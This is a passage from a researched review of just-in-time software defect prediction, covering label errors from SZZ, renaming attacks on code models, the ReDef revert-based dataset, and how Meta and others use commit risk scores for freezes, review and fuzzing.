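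They then trained and tested six models with the old labels and again with the corrected ones. LApredict, JIT-DIL (logistic regression) and Deeper (a deep belief network, a type of neural network) use only metrics. DeepJIT uses the commit message and code. JITLine (a random forest) and JIT-Fine (built on a pretrained code model) combine metrics and code, so Niu and colleagues tested the two parts separately. In another experiment with the corrected labels, they gave each model information about refactoring. The table shows F1 in each experiment.

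| Model | Old labels | Corrected labels | With refactoring information |
|---|---|---|---|
| LApredict | 5.9% | 6.2% | 5.4% |
| Deeper | 24.6% | 23.7% | 24.4% |
| JIT-DIL | 27.2% | 26.1% | 28.3% |
| JITLine, metrics | 14.7% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| JIT-Fine, metrics | 23.0% | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| DeepJIT | 23.0% | 23.1% | 23.4% |
| JITLine, code | 24.6% | 29.2% | 29.6% |
| JIT-Fine, code | 19.3% | 26.5% | 28.9% |

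Correcting the labels helped the code-reading parts of JITLine and JIT-Fine most. It barely affected the metric-based models, and Niu and colleagues interpret this as tolerance of label errors. Another possible reason is that these models can't distinguish a refactored line from a new one, so they can learn little from better labels. The corrections applied to both training and test commits, so the gains could come from better learning, fairer scoring or both.

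The refactoring information helped the metric-based parts of JITLine and JIT-Fine most. All metric-based models except LApredict received it as 66 extra metrics, such as the number of added lines that are pure refactoring. These metrics also count changed classes and methods, so some of the improvement may not come from recognising refactoring. For models that take code as input, Niu and colleagues moved refactored lines to the end of the input, where a length limit might cut them off. They also applied a rule that any commit consisting only of refactoring is clean.

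This is good evidence that the standard 14 metrics leave out something that matters. It is weaker evidence on robustness, because Niu and colleagues do not report how often the models flagged commits that contained only refactoring, and the commons-vfs commit is a single example. The assumption that refactoring is harmless also has limits, since they cite two earlier studies in which commits with refactoring were more likely to introduce bugs. A test based on refactoring would therefore have to check that each commit left the program's behaviour unchanged.

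### How reliable are the labels?

The ASR counts only correct predictions, so it depends on accurate labels. In *Problems with SZZ and features* (2022), Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues examined the labels of 38 Apache projects, partly by hand. Only about half of the commits that SZZ identified as bug fixes actually fixed a bug, and SZZ missed about a fifth of the real fixes.

The main cause was misfiled bug reports. For every report that developers had correctly filed as a bug, another 0.74 were something else, such as a request for an improvement, so only 1/1.74, or 57%, of the reported bugs were actual bugs. SZZ also made mistakes when linking reports to commits.

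These figures concern the commits that fix bugs, not the earlier commits that SZZ identifies as the source of those bugs, so they do not mean that half of all "buggy" labels are wrong. A false fix can make SZZ label a clean commit as buggy, but it can also lead SZZ to a commit that it would have labeled buggy anyway because of a genuine fix.

Afrić, Vukadin and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Study*, measured errors in the finished datasets. They compared four automatic methods of deciding whether a report describes a bug, using seven open-source repositories. The best method, the language model RoBERTa, produced datasets in which an average of 14.4% of instances had the wrong label. Because the other methods did worse, this figure should not be read as a typical error rate. If a seventh of the labels in a test set are wrong, a model that is right about every commit will appear to be 86%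 accurate.

Errors on this scale make the ASR uncertain too. In the earlier example of 1,000 test commits, the model agrees with the label on 800, and the attack reverses 400 of those predictions, for an ASR of 50%. If 140 labels are wrong and all of them are among the 800, the model was right about only 660 commits. If the attack reversed the predictions for all 140 mislabelled commits, those reversals corrected mistakes, and the true ASR is 260/660, or 39%. If it reversed none of them, the true ASR is 400/660, or 61%. This calculation assumes that changing the metrics never changes the true label.

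In experiments by Herbold and colleagues on predicting which files in a release are defective, wrong training labels had no significant effect on the results, but wrong test labels could significantly alter them. An earlier version of the paper gives an example with 100 files, of which 25 are defective but 50 are labelled defective. A model that flags every file appears to have a precision of 50%, but its true precision is 25%.

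Evidence on whether errors in training labels reduce the accuracy of JIT models is mixed. *SZZ in the time of Pull Requests* (2022) cites a study in which errors from one variant of SZZ significantly reduced accuracy, while errors from the basic version and another variant had little effect. Label errors could also affect which metrics an explanation-guided attack targets, since *An extensive empirical study of inconsistent labels in multi-version-project defect data sets* (2021) reports that inconsistent labels can considerably change both a model's interpretation and its scores.

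Some bugs are also too recent for anyone to have found them. In Zeng and colleagues' data, the median time between a bug's introduction and its fix ranged from 243 days for Go to 526 days for Qt, so they dropped recent commits. Even so, a "clean" label only means that nobody has yet traced a fix to the commit.

Label errors may also make size look more predictive than it is. The more lines a commit adds, the more likely it is that a later commit will change one of them. If SZZ wrongly treats that later commit as a bug fix, it will label the large commit as buggy whether or not it contained a bug. If each line had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing this error, SZZ would wrongly label 1% of 10-line commits and 63% of 1,000-line commits. Zeng and colleagues argue that the debate over SZZ does not affect their comparison because every model used the same labels. But if SZZ wrongly labels large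 commits as buggy more often than small ones, a model that only counts lines has an advantage. No experiment described here measures the size of that advantage.

### When a prediction should change but doesn't

A model can also be wrong because its prediction stays the same, particularly if it rates whole files from one release to the next. In *From Illusion to Insight*, Hesamolhokama, Rohani and colleagues (2025) trained models on one release of each of six Java projects and tested them on a later release. Most files appear in both releases and keep the same label, so a model can score well by recognising files it has already seen.

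To show this, they compared a random forest, which works from a numerical summary of each file's code, with a rule that involves no learning. The rule gives each file the label it had in the earlier release and labels every new file clean. The F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for defective and clean files.

| Project | Copied label, F1 | Random forest, F1 | Copied label, AUC | Random forest, AUC |
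|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucene | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Groovy | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Derby | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Camel | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| HBase | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| JRuby | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Copying the old label did at least as well as the random forest on F1 in every project. Hesamolhokama and colleagues conclude that leading models are indistinguishable from this rule. But the random forest ranked files better on all six projects, as measured by AUC, which suggests that the two do differ. Part of this gap exists because the copying rule can only sort files into two groups, while the random forest gives graded scores.

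The random forest did badly on the files that matter most. Among the Lucene files whose code had changed, its F1 was 0.90 if the label stayed the same and 0.24 if the label changed. Only about 25 of the 1,337 files in the newer Lucene release had gone from clean to defective after an edit, so these failures hardly affected the overall score. The model caught some of these files only because it had already wrongly flagged the earlier, clean version and repeated that prediction. It caught none of the others.

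Commits do not persist from one release to the next as files do, so this inflation does not directly apply to JIT models, but it shows why stability alone is a poor measure of robustness. A small edit can introduce a serious bug while barely changing a model's input. The copying rule ignores the code, so no edit could reverse its predictions and its ASR would be zero. Yet it would miss every bug that an edit introduced into a clean file.

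## Are models that read the code itself more robust?

Unlike a model that uses only metrics, a model that takes the text of a change as input could in principle distinguish a new division by zero from a tidied comment. It also gives an attacker different things to change, such as variable names, which a developer can choose freely.

### How the text of a commit becomes an input

Hoang, Dam and colleagues, in *DeepJIT*, describe a neural network that takes the commit message and the changed lines. It processes the code as follows:

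1. Drop comments and blank lines, and split each remaining line into words.
2. Replace every number with one placeholder. Replace every word that is rare in the commits, or missing from the training data, with a second placeholder that stands for "unknown".
3. Put a marker at the start of each line to show whether the commit added or deleted it.
4. Turn each word into a list of numbers, which the network learns during training.
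5. Slide small filters along each line, a few words at a time, and keep each filter's strongest response. Do the same across the lines of a file, then join the results for all the files.

A similar network processes the message, and a final layer combines the two outputs into a risk score. The published code described earlier did not follow this intended design.

*The Best of Both Worlds* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced JIT-Fine, which builds on CodeBERT, a code language model. CodeBERT takes the commit message, the added lines and the deleted lines, in that order and with a marker before each group of lines, and turns this text into 768 numbers. JIT-Fine also takes Kamei's 14 metrics and expands them into a longer list so that the 768 numbers don't outweigh them. On JIT-Defects4J, the text alone gave an F1 of 0.375, the metrics alone 0.230 and the two together 0.431. Niu and colleagues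 later got only 0.193 for the code part using the original labels of the same dataset, so the advantage of text over metrics depends on the set-up.

JIT-Fine uses the metrics too, so anyone who can overwrite them can still attack it in feature space. Both models also use the commit message, which the author can reword without changing the code.

### What a rename changes

Suppose a commit adds the line "if (count > limit) reset(count);" and the author renames "count" to "qty" before submitting the commit. If the variable appears only on lines that the commit already changes, all 14 metrics stay the same. If it also appears on ten other lines, la and ld each rise by ten, but the file and author histories stay the same.

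DeepJIT represents "qty" with different numbers than the original name, so the renaming can change the score. If "qty" is rare or new, the network receives the "unknown" placeholder instead. Every unfamiliar name produces this same input, so an attacker who wants to try several alternatives has to pick names that the network learned in training.

Padding a commit with comments raises la (lines added), which may change a metric-based model's prediction, but DeepJIT removes comments before it processes the code.

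### Renaming attacks on whole functions

Most research on renaming concerns models that take finished code as input, not code changes. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, attacked a network that predicts method names. It correctly named a sorting method "sort" with 98.5% confidence. After they renamed one variable from "array" to "ttypes", it predicted "contains" with almost 100% confidence. Adding an unused variable also changed the prediction.

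Their attack is white-box. It computes which other name in the network's vocabulary would push the output fastest towards the wrong answer, substitutes it for the current name throughout the method, checks the prediction and repeats if necessary. It changed up to 94% of predictions to some wrong answer, and up to 89% to an answer the attacker had picked in advance.

None of these tasks was defect prediction, but one was similar. A second network had to choose which variable belonged in a gap in the code. When Yefet and colleagues renamed a local variable in a different method, the network chose the wrong field. That field had the same type as the correct one, so the code would still compile but would contain a bug.

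*Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022) does cover defect prediction, again from finished code. Its attack, CARROT, also uses the model's gradient to choose edits, and can change statements as well as names. It reduced the F1 of four older neural networks almost to zero. Across all the tasks in the study, finding a successful edit took an average of 2.4 seconds and 192 queries. *Shield broken* (2026) reports that small edits can still fool vulnerability detectors built on large language models.

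These attacks define a small change differently from the attacks on metrics. The edit can be visible, as when a variable is renamed, but the program must still do the same thing. *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (2020) avoids the word "robustness" for a model's ability to keep its prediction after such an edit, because in image research the word implies a change that nobody can see. If the original prediction was correct and the edit preserved the program's behaviour, a changed prediction is a mistake.

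### Do the edits leave behaviour unchanged?

Edits meant to preserve a program's behaviour often change it. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) found 28 publications that used such edits, covering 94 kinds. Renaming variables was the most common, appearing in 25 of the 28. The researchers took 39 transformations from the four publications whose shared code best suited their data, applied them to C and C++ functions, and checked up to 20 results for each by hand. For 23 of the 39, they found at least one function whose behaviour had changed.

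One transformation moved the definition of a loop counter into the first loop that used it, so the counter no longer existed in a second loop that also used it. Some other problems came from reuse, as when a renaming tool did not account for assembly code embedded in a function.

The figure of 23 out of 39 counts kinds of edit, not edited programs, so a kind of edit that fails on one function in 20 counts as invalid even though it works on the other 19. Hort and colleagues also did not check the code behind CARROT or the attacks by Yefet and colleagues, who had used only renaming and unused code because these are the easiest edits to apply safely.

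Even so, the result makes earlier success rates less certain. Suppose an attack reverses 600 of 1,000 correct predictions, a success rate of 60%, but 200 of the 1,000 edited programs no longer behave like the originals. Only the other 800 are a fair test. The true success rate is 50% (400/800) if the attack reversed the predictions for all 200 invalid programs, and 75% (600/800) if it reversed none of them. Invalid edits can therefore make a model look either less or more robust than it is, and researchers can't tell which without checking the edits.

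The 16 transformations that passed the check still changed 49% of the predictions of two vulnerability detectors, VulBERTa and PLBART. About half of those changes went from vulnerable to safe and half the other way. Labelling each edited function at random would have changed about as many predictions. The four transformations that applied to every function altered only whitespace, comments and code that never runs.

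Hort and colleagues tried to use this instability to improve accuracy by combining a model's answers for equivalent versions of each function, but accuracy fell. VulBERTa was right on 64.7% of the original functions, but on only 51% to 53% when its answers for the different versions were combined by simple voting or averaging. Labelling every function safe would have been right about 54% of the time.

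### When the prediction ought to change

Two programs that behave the same should get the same prediction, but reversing a code change should often reverse the prediction. For example, replacing "use(p);" with "if (p) use(p);" fixes a crash that occurs when the pointer p is null. The table compares the correct predictions for three versions of this change with the predictions of two invented models.

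| Change | Right answer | Model that always says "clean" | Model that relies on the name "p" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the null check | Clean | Clean | Clean |
| Adds the null check, with p renamed q | Clean | Clean | Buggy |
| Removes the null check | Buggy | Clean | Clean |

A renaming attack would not reveal any fault in the model that always predicts "clean", because its prediction never changes. The other model's prediction wrongly changes when the name changes and wrongly stays the same when the fix is turned into a bug.

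*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies that edit the inputs of code models to test whether the models withstand the edits. *ReDef* (Nam, Kim and colleagues) runs the opposite test on code changes labelled for JIT defect prediction.

### Building the ReDef dataset

The labels come from reverts, which are commits that undo an earlier commit. Nam and colleagues searched 22 large C and C++ projects for reverts that identify the commit they undo, and kept the undone commits that had changed a single function. Developers also revert commits for reasons other than bugs, such as a change of policy, so the researchers had the language model GPT-4o assess each undone commit three times, using the commit messages and the function before and after the change. They kept a commit only if GPT-4o judged all three times that it had introduced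 a bug or failed to fix one. This cut 6,257 candidates to 3,164 defective changes.

The 10,268 clean changes come from the same projects and similar periods. Each function had to have at least one later commit, and none of its next five commits could mention words such as "revert" or "regression". GPT-4o then filtered these cases too.

Two of the researchers audited 100 of the defective changes and judged 92 labels correct, 5 ambiguous and 3 wrong. That compares well with SZZ, although the audit did not cover changes labeled clean. The more accurate labels come with a narrower dataset, which leaves out bugs that developers fixed without a revert and commits that touch several functions. A large share of its changes also come from Linux and Chromium.

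### Five ways to present a change

Nam and colleagues trained four code language models: CodeBERT, CodeT5+, UniXcoder and the much larger Qwen2.5-7B. They presented each change in five ways and trained every combination ten times with different random seeds to average out chance differences. The table gives the mean F1 for CodeBERT, the best of the four, and for Qwen2.5 with the shorter of two input limits.

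| Format | What the model receives | CodeBERT | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After only | The function after the change | 0.373 | 0.339 |
| After with markers | The same, with a marker on each changed line | 0.352 | 0.342 |
| Before and after | Both versions of the function | 0.352 | 0.338 |
| Tagged diff | The changed lines and some context, tagged as added or deleted | 0.395 | 0.354 |
| Two blocks | All the added lines, then all the deleted lines | 0.397 | 0.350 |

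The tagged diff follows DeepJIT and the two blocks follow JIT-Fine, but neither format includes commit messages. These two formats probably did best because they are short. CodeBERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and about half or more of the functions are longer than that, so a format that includes the whole function may cut off the changed lines.

No combination reached an F1 of 0.4. The changes may be unusually hard to judge, since the project's own developers had accepted every defective one before somebody reverted it.

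### Four distortions

Nam and colleagues then distorted the four formats that show what changed and tested CodeBERT and Qwen2.5 on them. In the null-check example, swapping the two blocks puts "use(p);" under the heading for added lines and "if (p) use(p);" under the one for deleted lines. The input now shows a commit that removes the check, but the label is still "clean". If a model had learned what the change does, its prediction should no longer match the label, so its F1 should fall.

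| Format | Distortion | Applied in | CodeBERT F1 | Qwen2.5 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After with markers | Markers at random places | Training and testing | 0.352 → 0.353 | 0.342 → 0.333 |
| Before and after | Versions swapped half the time | Testing only | 0.352 → 0.354 | 0.338 → 0.339 |
| Tagged diff | Every tag reversed | Testing only | 0.395 → 0.392 | 0.354 → 0.341 |
| Two blocks | Contents swapped half the time | Training and testing | 0.397 → 0.395 | 0.350 → 0.350 |

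The largest loss, for Qwen2.5 with reversed tags, was 0.0126.

The dataset's categories allow a rough estimate of how far F1 should have fallen. The clean changes comprise 6,524 bug fixes and 3,744 harmless improvements. The defective ones comprise 1,795 that introduce a bug, 1,270 failed fixes and about a hundred that are neither. Reversing a fix brings the bug back, and reversing a change that introduced a bug removes it. If undoing an improvement is harmless and undoing a failed fix leaves the code faulty, the correct label changes for about 62% of the dataset. A perfect model's F1, scored against the original labels, would then fall from 1 to about 0.23 if every change were reversed, and to about 0.51 if half were.

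The two distortions that Nam and colleagues applied only in testing are the more direct evidence. The models had learned from correct inputs, and reversing the tags afterwards made little difference, so they can't have relied on the tags much. When the training data is distorted too, a model can't learn which block is which, so the unchanged F1 shows instead that this information had not been helping.

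An experiment with another JIT model, Com, supports the same conclusion. Com puts a header on code to show whether the commit added or deleted it. *Bridging Expert Knowledge with Deep Learning Techniques for Just-In-Time Defect Prediction* (2024) reports that removing the headers lowered Com's F1 only from 49.3% to 49.2%, and its AUC from 75.3% to 74.8%.

But here too, F1 can stay stable while individual predictions flip, because the flips can cancel out, and *ReDef* does not report how many flipped. It shows that the models' accuracy did not depend on the direction of the change, but not that their individual predictions stayed the same.

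### Did the models have anything to lose?

A model that guesses at random will score the same however much its input is distorted, so a stable score doesn't by itself show robustness. This is a serious problem here because the original scores were so low. About 23.6% of the changes in the dataset are defective, so flagging every change would give a precision of 23.6%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.38. CodeBERT's best F1 is barely higher than this, and Qwen2.5's is lower.

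Nam and colleagues reply that all the models beat random baselines by a clear margin, and that even a weak model should do worse when the logic of a change is reversed. Precision is a better guide to this than F1, because flagging more changes at random doesn't raise it. These are the figures for the tagged diff:

| | CodeBERT | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision if the model flagged changes at random | 23.6% | 23.6% |
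| Precision with correct tags | 30.8% | 25.8% |
| Precision with reversed tags | 30.7% | 24.3% |

The reply holds for CodeBERT. Its advantage over random flagging was about seven percentage points, and it kept nearly all of it, so what it had learned did not depend on which lines were new. It also reached a precision of 29.0% in the "after only" format, where the input does not show what the commit changed. Most of its small advantage therefore seems to come from recognising risky functions rather than risky edits.

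The reply is much weaker for Qwen2.5. Its advantage was only about two points, and reversing the tags removed roughly two-thirds of it, so the loss was small in F1 but large as a share of what the model had learned. Precision varied by about a point between training runs, which makes the two-thirds figure rough, but the fall in F1 was statistically significant. Qwen2.5 may have made some use of the tags but was bad at the task.

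### Larger and newer models

The largest model, Qwen2.5, did worst in this experiment, but this is weak evidence about the effect of size because the models were trained differently. Nam and colleagues updated all the weights of the three smaller models over six passes through the data, but trained Qwen2.5 for one pass and updated only a small set of added weights. They also balanced the classes differently, repeating defective examples for Qwen2.5 and giving them more weight for the other models. Without any training on the task, Qwen2.5's precision on the two-block format was about 24%, no better than random flagging.

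Qwen2.5-7B is also small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the result may not hold for current models. Nam and colleagues suggest repeating the test on larger models. *KG-Commit* (2026) notes that recent JIT research has adopted pretrained code models, while several studies doubt that the added complexity is always necessary. Hesamolhokama and colleagues have given larger language models the diff between two versions of a file, but they had the models rate files from one release to the next rather than commits.

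The nearest commit-level evidence from 2026 is for a different task, finding the commit that introduced a bug from a known fix. SZZ fails at this when the fix only adds code, because there is no old line to trace. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) describes an agent, a language model that can search a repository over many steps. It searches successively narrower ranges of past versions for the bug, and its F1 was at least nine percentage points higher than any earlier method's on four datasets. Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSZZ*, report that their agent found up to four times as many bug-introducing commits when the bug and its fix were in different files.

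Once they have the fix, these agents can evidently work out how an old change caused a bug. A JIT model has to judge the change before anyone has reported a bug. Neither study tests whether the agents could do that, or whether renaming a variable would change their answers.

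## What do the results mean for teams that use these models?

The harm from a reversed prediction depends on how a team uses it. If a low risk score lets a commit skip review, a hidden bug can go straight into the product, whereas somebody still reads the commit if the score only moves it down the review queue. Meta has published the most detail about how risk scores are used. Its Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a code change is to cause a serious outage, and Meta (2025) counted 19 uses for the score.

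### What teams do with a prediction

Meta's best-documented use of these models is blocking risky merges. The company used to freeze parts of its code when an outage would do the most harm, such as during the holiday shopping season. Now it can block only the riskiest changes. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers set the risk score above which a change is blocked. They decide what share of changes to block, score several months of past changes, and pick the threshold that would have blocked that share. Developers whose changes score above it can wait until the freeze ends, choose an approved reason to go ahead, or ask for special permission.

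In a three-day freeze in July 2023, the system blocked 26% of changes, but their authors released about a third of the blocked changes by choosing an approved reason. That winter, a newer model blocked 16% of changes. Compared with the previous winter, 42% more changes went in and outages fell by 52%. There was no control group, so other differences between the two years may explain part of the drop in outages.

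*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) compares the logistic regression then in use at Meta with a large language model. Many of the regression's inputs resemble Kamei's metrics, such as the number of files and how many developers have changed them. Another input is whether a file was involved in an earlier outage. The language model takes the change's title, test plan and code. Its developers trained it on Meta's past code changes, then on changes that had or had not caused outages. The table shows the share of outage-causing changes that each model would have caught.

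| Share of changes blocked | Logistic regression | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Meta's experts trace outages to their causes by hand, so these labels should be more reliable than SZZ's. But only 305 of the about 181,000 changes in the test data caused outages. If the language model blocked 5% of changes, it would block roughly 9,050 to catch 80 outages, or one outage per 113 blocked changes.

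Meta also uses the score to prompt extra review. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows a warning on the riskiest 5% of changes and adds another reviewer. Developers can bypass the warning if they give a reason.

Teams can also use risk scores to help decide which changes skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that merges a change without human review if the change satisfies fixed rules, its risk score is low enough, and a language model reviews it and is at least 8 out of 10 confident that it is safe. By default, the risk score must be in the lowest 5% for changes written by people and in the lowest 50% for changes from AI tools with a good safety record.

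Other companies have published less about live use. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a model for letting safe changes through deployment freezes at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service. On data from 2024, it had a precision of 92.6% and a recall of 78.8%, but the researchers had yet to run it alongside live events. It uses only features of the change itself, partly because historical data at Prime Video soon goes out of date. Van der Laan (2021), in *Deep Just-in-Time Defect Prediction at Adyen*, tested models meant to help reviewers at a payments company and found that DeepJIT and CC2Vec beat metric-based models. Bludau and Pretschner also cite studies of Ubisoft's CLEVER, which combines code metrics with a search for duplicated code, and of a method at Alibaba that accounts for inspection effort.

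### Using predictions to direct fuzzing

Predictions can also direct computing time. Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs to try to make it crash, and Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for more than 1,300 open-source projects. In their October 2026 study, Kato and colleagues tested whether commit metrics can show when extra fuzzing is worthwhile. They summed or averaged each day's commit metrics to predict whether that day's commits had introduced a vulnerability. Their data covers 15 projects and 15,210 days, of which 2.28% had a known vulnerability.

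Kamei's 14 metrics alone gave an AUC of 0.60. Adding measures of how much of the code the fuzzer had run raised it to 0.71. The best model combined those measures with features taken from the changed code and reached 0.74, but only 6% of the days it flagged had a vulnerability. The accuracy may also be slightly overstated, because the fuzzing measures were recorded after the commits, and fuzzing found 16% of the vulnerabilities on the day they appeared.

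Kato and colleagues then simulated extra fuzzing on the flagged days, counting one day of a project's normal fuzzing as a session. The most efficient strategy based the number of added sessions on the number of changed lines. It found 121 of 968 vulnerabilities and took 92 sessions per vulnerability found. Giving every flagged day the same number of sessions, a median from other projects, found 209 but took 172 sessions for each.

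This use can tolerate a lot of wrong predictions. A false alarm wastes computing time, and code with a missed vulnerability still gets the usual fuzzing. Splitting a commit also helps an attacker less here, because the system adds up the lines changed over the whole day, so the attacker would have to spread the parts over several days.

The table compares the main uses.

| Use | If a buggy commit is predicted clean | If a clean commit is predicted buggy |
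|---|---|---|
| Waiving review | Nobody reads it before it merges | A person reviews it as usual |
| Blocking a merge | It goes through the usual checks | The author waits or asks for an exception |
| Showing a warning | It gets the usual review | A reviewer spends extra time on it |
| Ordering a review queue | A reviewer reads it later | A reviewer reads it sooner than necessary |
| Allocating fuzzing | It gets the usual fuzzing | The extra fuzzing is wasted |

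### What a team would notice

Suppose a model rates 1,000 commits, of which 200 are buggy. It flags 140 of the buggy commits and 200 of the clean ones, so it is right about 740 commits. The table shows what happens if one contributor hides seven bugs that the model would have caught, or if the model instead flags 150 more clean commits.

| | Buggy commits flagged | Clean commits flagged | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate |
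|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 140 | 200 | 41% | 70% | |
| Seven bugs hidden | 133 | 200 | 40% | 66.5% | 0.9% |
| 150 more false alarms | 140 | 350 | 29% | 70% | 20% |

Even if the team monitored recall, it could easily miss the seven hidden bugs. With 200 buggy commits, chance alone typically moves recall by about three percentage points, so a fall of 3.5 points would not stand out. The team also could not measure recall until it had found the bugs, which can take many months.

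Recall for a single contributor could change far more. If a contributor made ten buggy commits and the model would have caught seven, hiding those seven from the model would cut recall on that contributor's commits from 70% to zero.

Teams would notice the extra false alarms much sooner, because the number of flagged commits rises from 340 to 490, which they can see without labels. But false alarms can also hide bugs if reviewers cannot keep up. If reviewers had time for only 340 commits and chose among the flagged ones at random, they would read about 97 of the 140 buggy commits that the model caught and miss the other 43. They would miss six times as many bugs this way as the contributor hid, although the model's recall would still be 70%.

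### Deliberate attacks

Nobody appears to have documented an attack on a deployed defect predictor. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a bug that an attacker hid from the model looks like any other bug the model missed.

A saboteur may not need to attack the model. When Meta's language model blocks 10% of changes, 58% of the changes that would cause an outage still get through. The author of a blocked change can also choose an approved reason for an exception, which is easier than working out which metrics to alter.

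An insider who wanted to attack the model could get help from the review tool itself. Abreu and colleagues show that Meta's tool gives developers the risk score for their change, the reasons for the score and possible ways to lower it. The explanation-guided attack has to derive much of this information. A developer could revise the change without intercepting any data, although the revisions would have to be ones that a real commit can contain.

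### Developers who learn what lowers the score

There is better evidence that ordinary developers respond to a risk score. Paraspatki and colleagues ran a randomised trial on 15,794 of Meta's riskiest changes. Half went through normal review. The other half got the extra reviewer, and developers saw a warning if they tried to merge one of these changes without resolving the risk. Compared with normal review, the share of changes that ended below the high-risk threshold was 9.56% higher in relative terms, and developers abandoned 13% more changes.

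According to Paraspatki and colleagues, developers often rework a risky change to get it below the threshold and avoid the additional review. Some of this rework probably made the code safer, since reviewers wrote 6% more comments and developers produced 5% more versions. But as the paper acknowledges, a lower score is only a change in the model's output. The trial did not measure whether outages fell, so it does not show how much of the rework made the code safer and how much only lowered the score.

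Splitting a commit is an obvious way to game a model that relies on size. In the earlier invented example, splitting got a buggy commit past the model without changing the final code. The trial did not test for splitting. Smaller commits can be easier to review, so a developer who splits one may be following good practice.

A defect-prediction model can encourage bad practice. In an analysis of past changes at Meta, Mockus and colleagues found that changes with more reviewers and better-tested files had higher predicted risk. They attribute this to engineers already recognising risky code and giving it more scrutiny, though some bugs still get through. A developer trying to lower the predicted risk would ask for fewer reviews and write fewer tests. They decided not to deploy a model that appeared to encourage this. Many of the metrics overlap, so they could choose others without losing much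 accuracy.

The same model gave lower scores to changes with longer test plans. That makes sense if a longer plan means more testing, but a developer could lengthen the plan without running another test.

### Unintended changes in how people write code

Metrics also shift when nobody is trying to influence a model. Van der Laan cites a study by McIntosh and Kamei, which found that just-in-time (JIT) models lose much of their ability to separate buggy from clean changes unless teams retrain them. The metrics that matter most also change as a project develops.

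Adams and colleagues report that the number of significant lines per change merged by a person at Meta recently rose by 106% in a year. In the invented model, a commit that adds 80 lines in 3 files that 4 developers have worked on scores 40%. If the same work now takes 160 lines, the score rises to 60% and the model flags the commit. That 20-point rise is almost as large as the 21 points in the mobile-app attack.

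Whether the new prediction is wrong depends on why the commit grew. Doubling the amount of new logic may well add risk, but the commit may be no riskier if the extra lines are routine tests. A team can stop the number of flags from growing by resetting its threshold to flag a fixed share of recent commits, but the model may still rank the commits badly.

### When an AI agent makes the commit

AI agents make the experience metrics harder to interpret. An agent can build up a large exp, the count of an author's earlier commits, without learning anything from them. Meta's RACER, which uses an AI agent for routine changes such as removing unused code, merges about 3,000 changes a week. An account with that output would reach an exp of 156,000 in a year. Taking logarithms reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, since the natural logarithm of 156,000 is about 12, compared with 4.6 for a developer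 with 100 commits.

The metrics also depend on who is recorded as the commit's author. Kato and colleagues identify authors by email address, so an agent that commits under a developer's address inherits that person's experience. An agent with a new address would appear to be a beginner. If ten developers commit through one agent account, ndev is one instead of ten. In the invented model, this lowers z by 2.7, enough to reduce a score of 80% to about 21%.

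RADAR judges agents by their results instead. RACER works from runbooks, which are stored instructions for one type of change. RADAR merges a runbook's changes without human review only if the runbook has caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, has few reverts and reviewer rejections, and has a minimum number of merged changes. This record is closer to what experience is supposed to measure, but it could become misleading if somebody replaces the agent's model or gives the agent harder work.

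There is limited evidence on whether AI agents write buggier code than people. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares pull requests (proposed code changes) from both and finds no greater risk of defects from agents. However, it identifies bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "crash" in commit messages, so its labels probably contain many errors. If the finding is right and agents also write larger commits, a model that relies on commit size will flag too many of the agents' commits.

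The number of commits is growing too. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026) links this growth to coding agents and reports that GitHub recorded one billion commits in 2025. By early April 2026, GitHub was processing 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. At Meta, changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. The share of changes that reviewers reach within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups have thousands of changes waiting for review.

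This growth can weaken a defect predictor's protection even if its accuracy stays the same. Suppose the team in the example receives 1,510 commits instead of 1,000, with the same share of them buggy. The model flags 513 commits, but reviewers still have time for only 340. If they choose from the flagged commits at random, they reach about 140 buggy ones, as before. That is 46% of the 302 buggy commits, down from 70%.

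### Are there other checks behind the model?

The attacks probably matter little where a model only adds scrutiny. At Meta, changes normally go through peer review, automated tests and a gradual release, and engineers watch for problems afterwards. If an attacker gets a bug past a model that only assigns an extra reviewer, the bug still has to get past all of these checks. The team is no worse off than without the model, provided that reviewers have not become less careful with commits the model does not flag.

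There is more reason for concern when a team skips a check because the model predicts that a commit is clean. Two teams could handle the 1,000 commits from the earlier example differently, with each review independently catching half of the buggy commits it covers. One team reviews every commit and gives flagged ones a second review, while the other reviews only flagged commits.

| | Bugs that escape, no attack | Bugs that escape, seven hidden |
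|---|---|---|
| Every commit reviewed, flagged ones twice | 65 | 66.75 |
| Only flagged commits reviewed | 130 | 133.5 |

When a clean prediction waives review, the attack lets through an average of 3.5 extra bugs instead of 1.75. But waiving review does far more damage than the attack, because the model misses 60 bugs even when nobody attacks it. Ordinary misses are therefore the larger problem for most teams. A saboteur may need only one bug to get through, however, and skipping review removes any chance that a reviewer will catch it.

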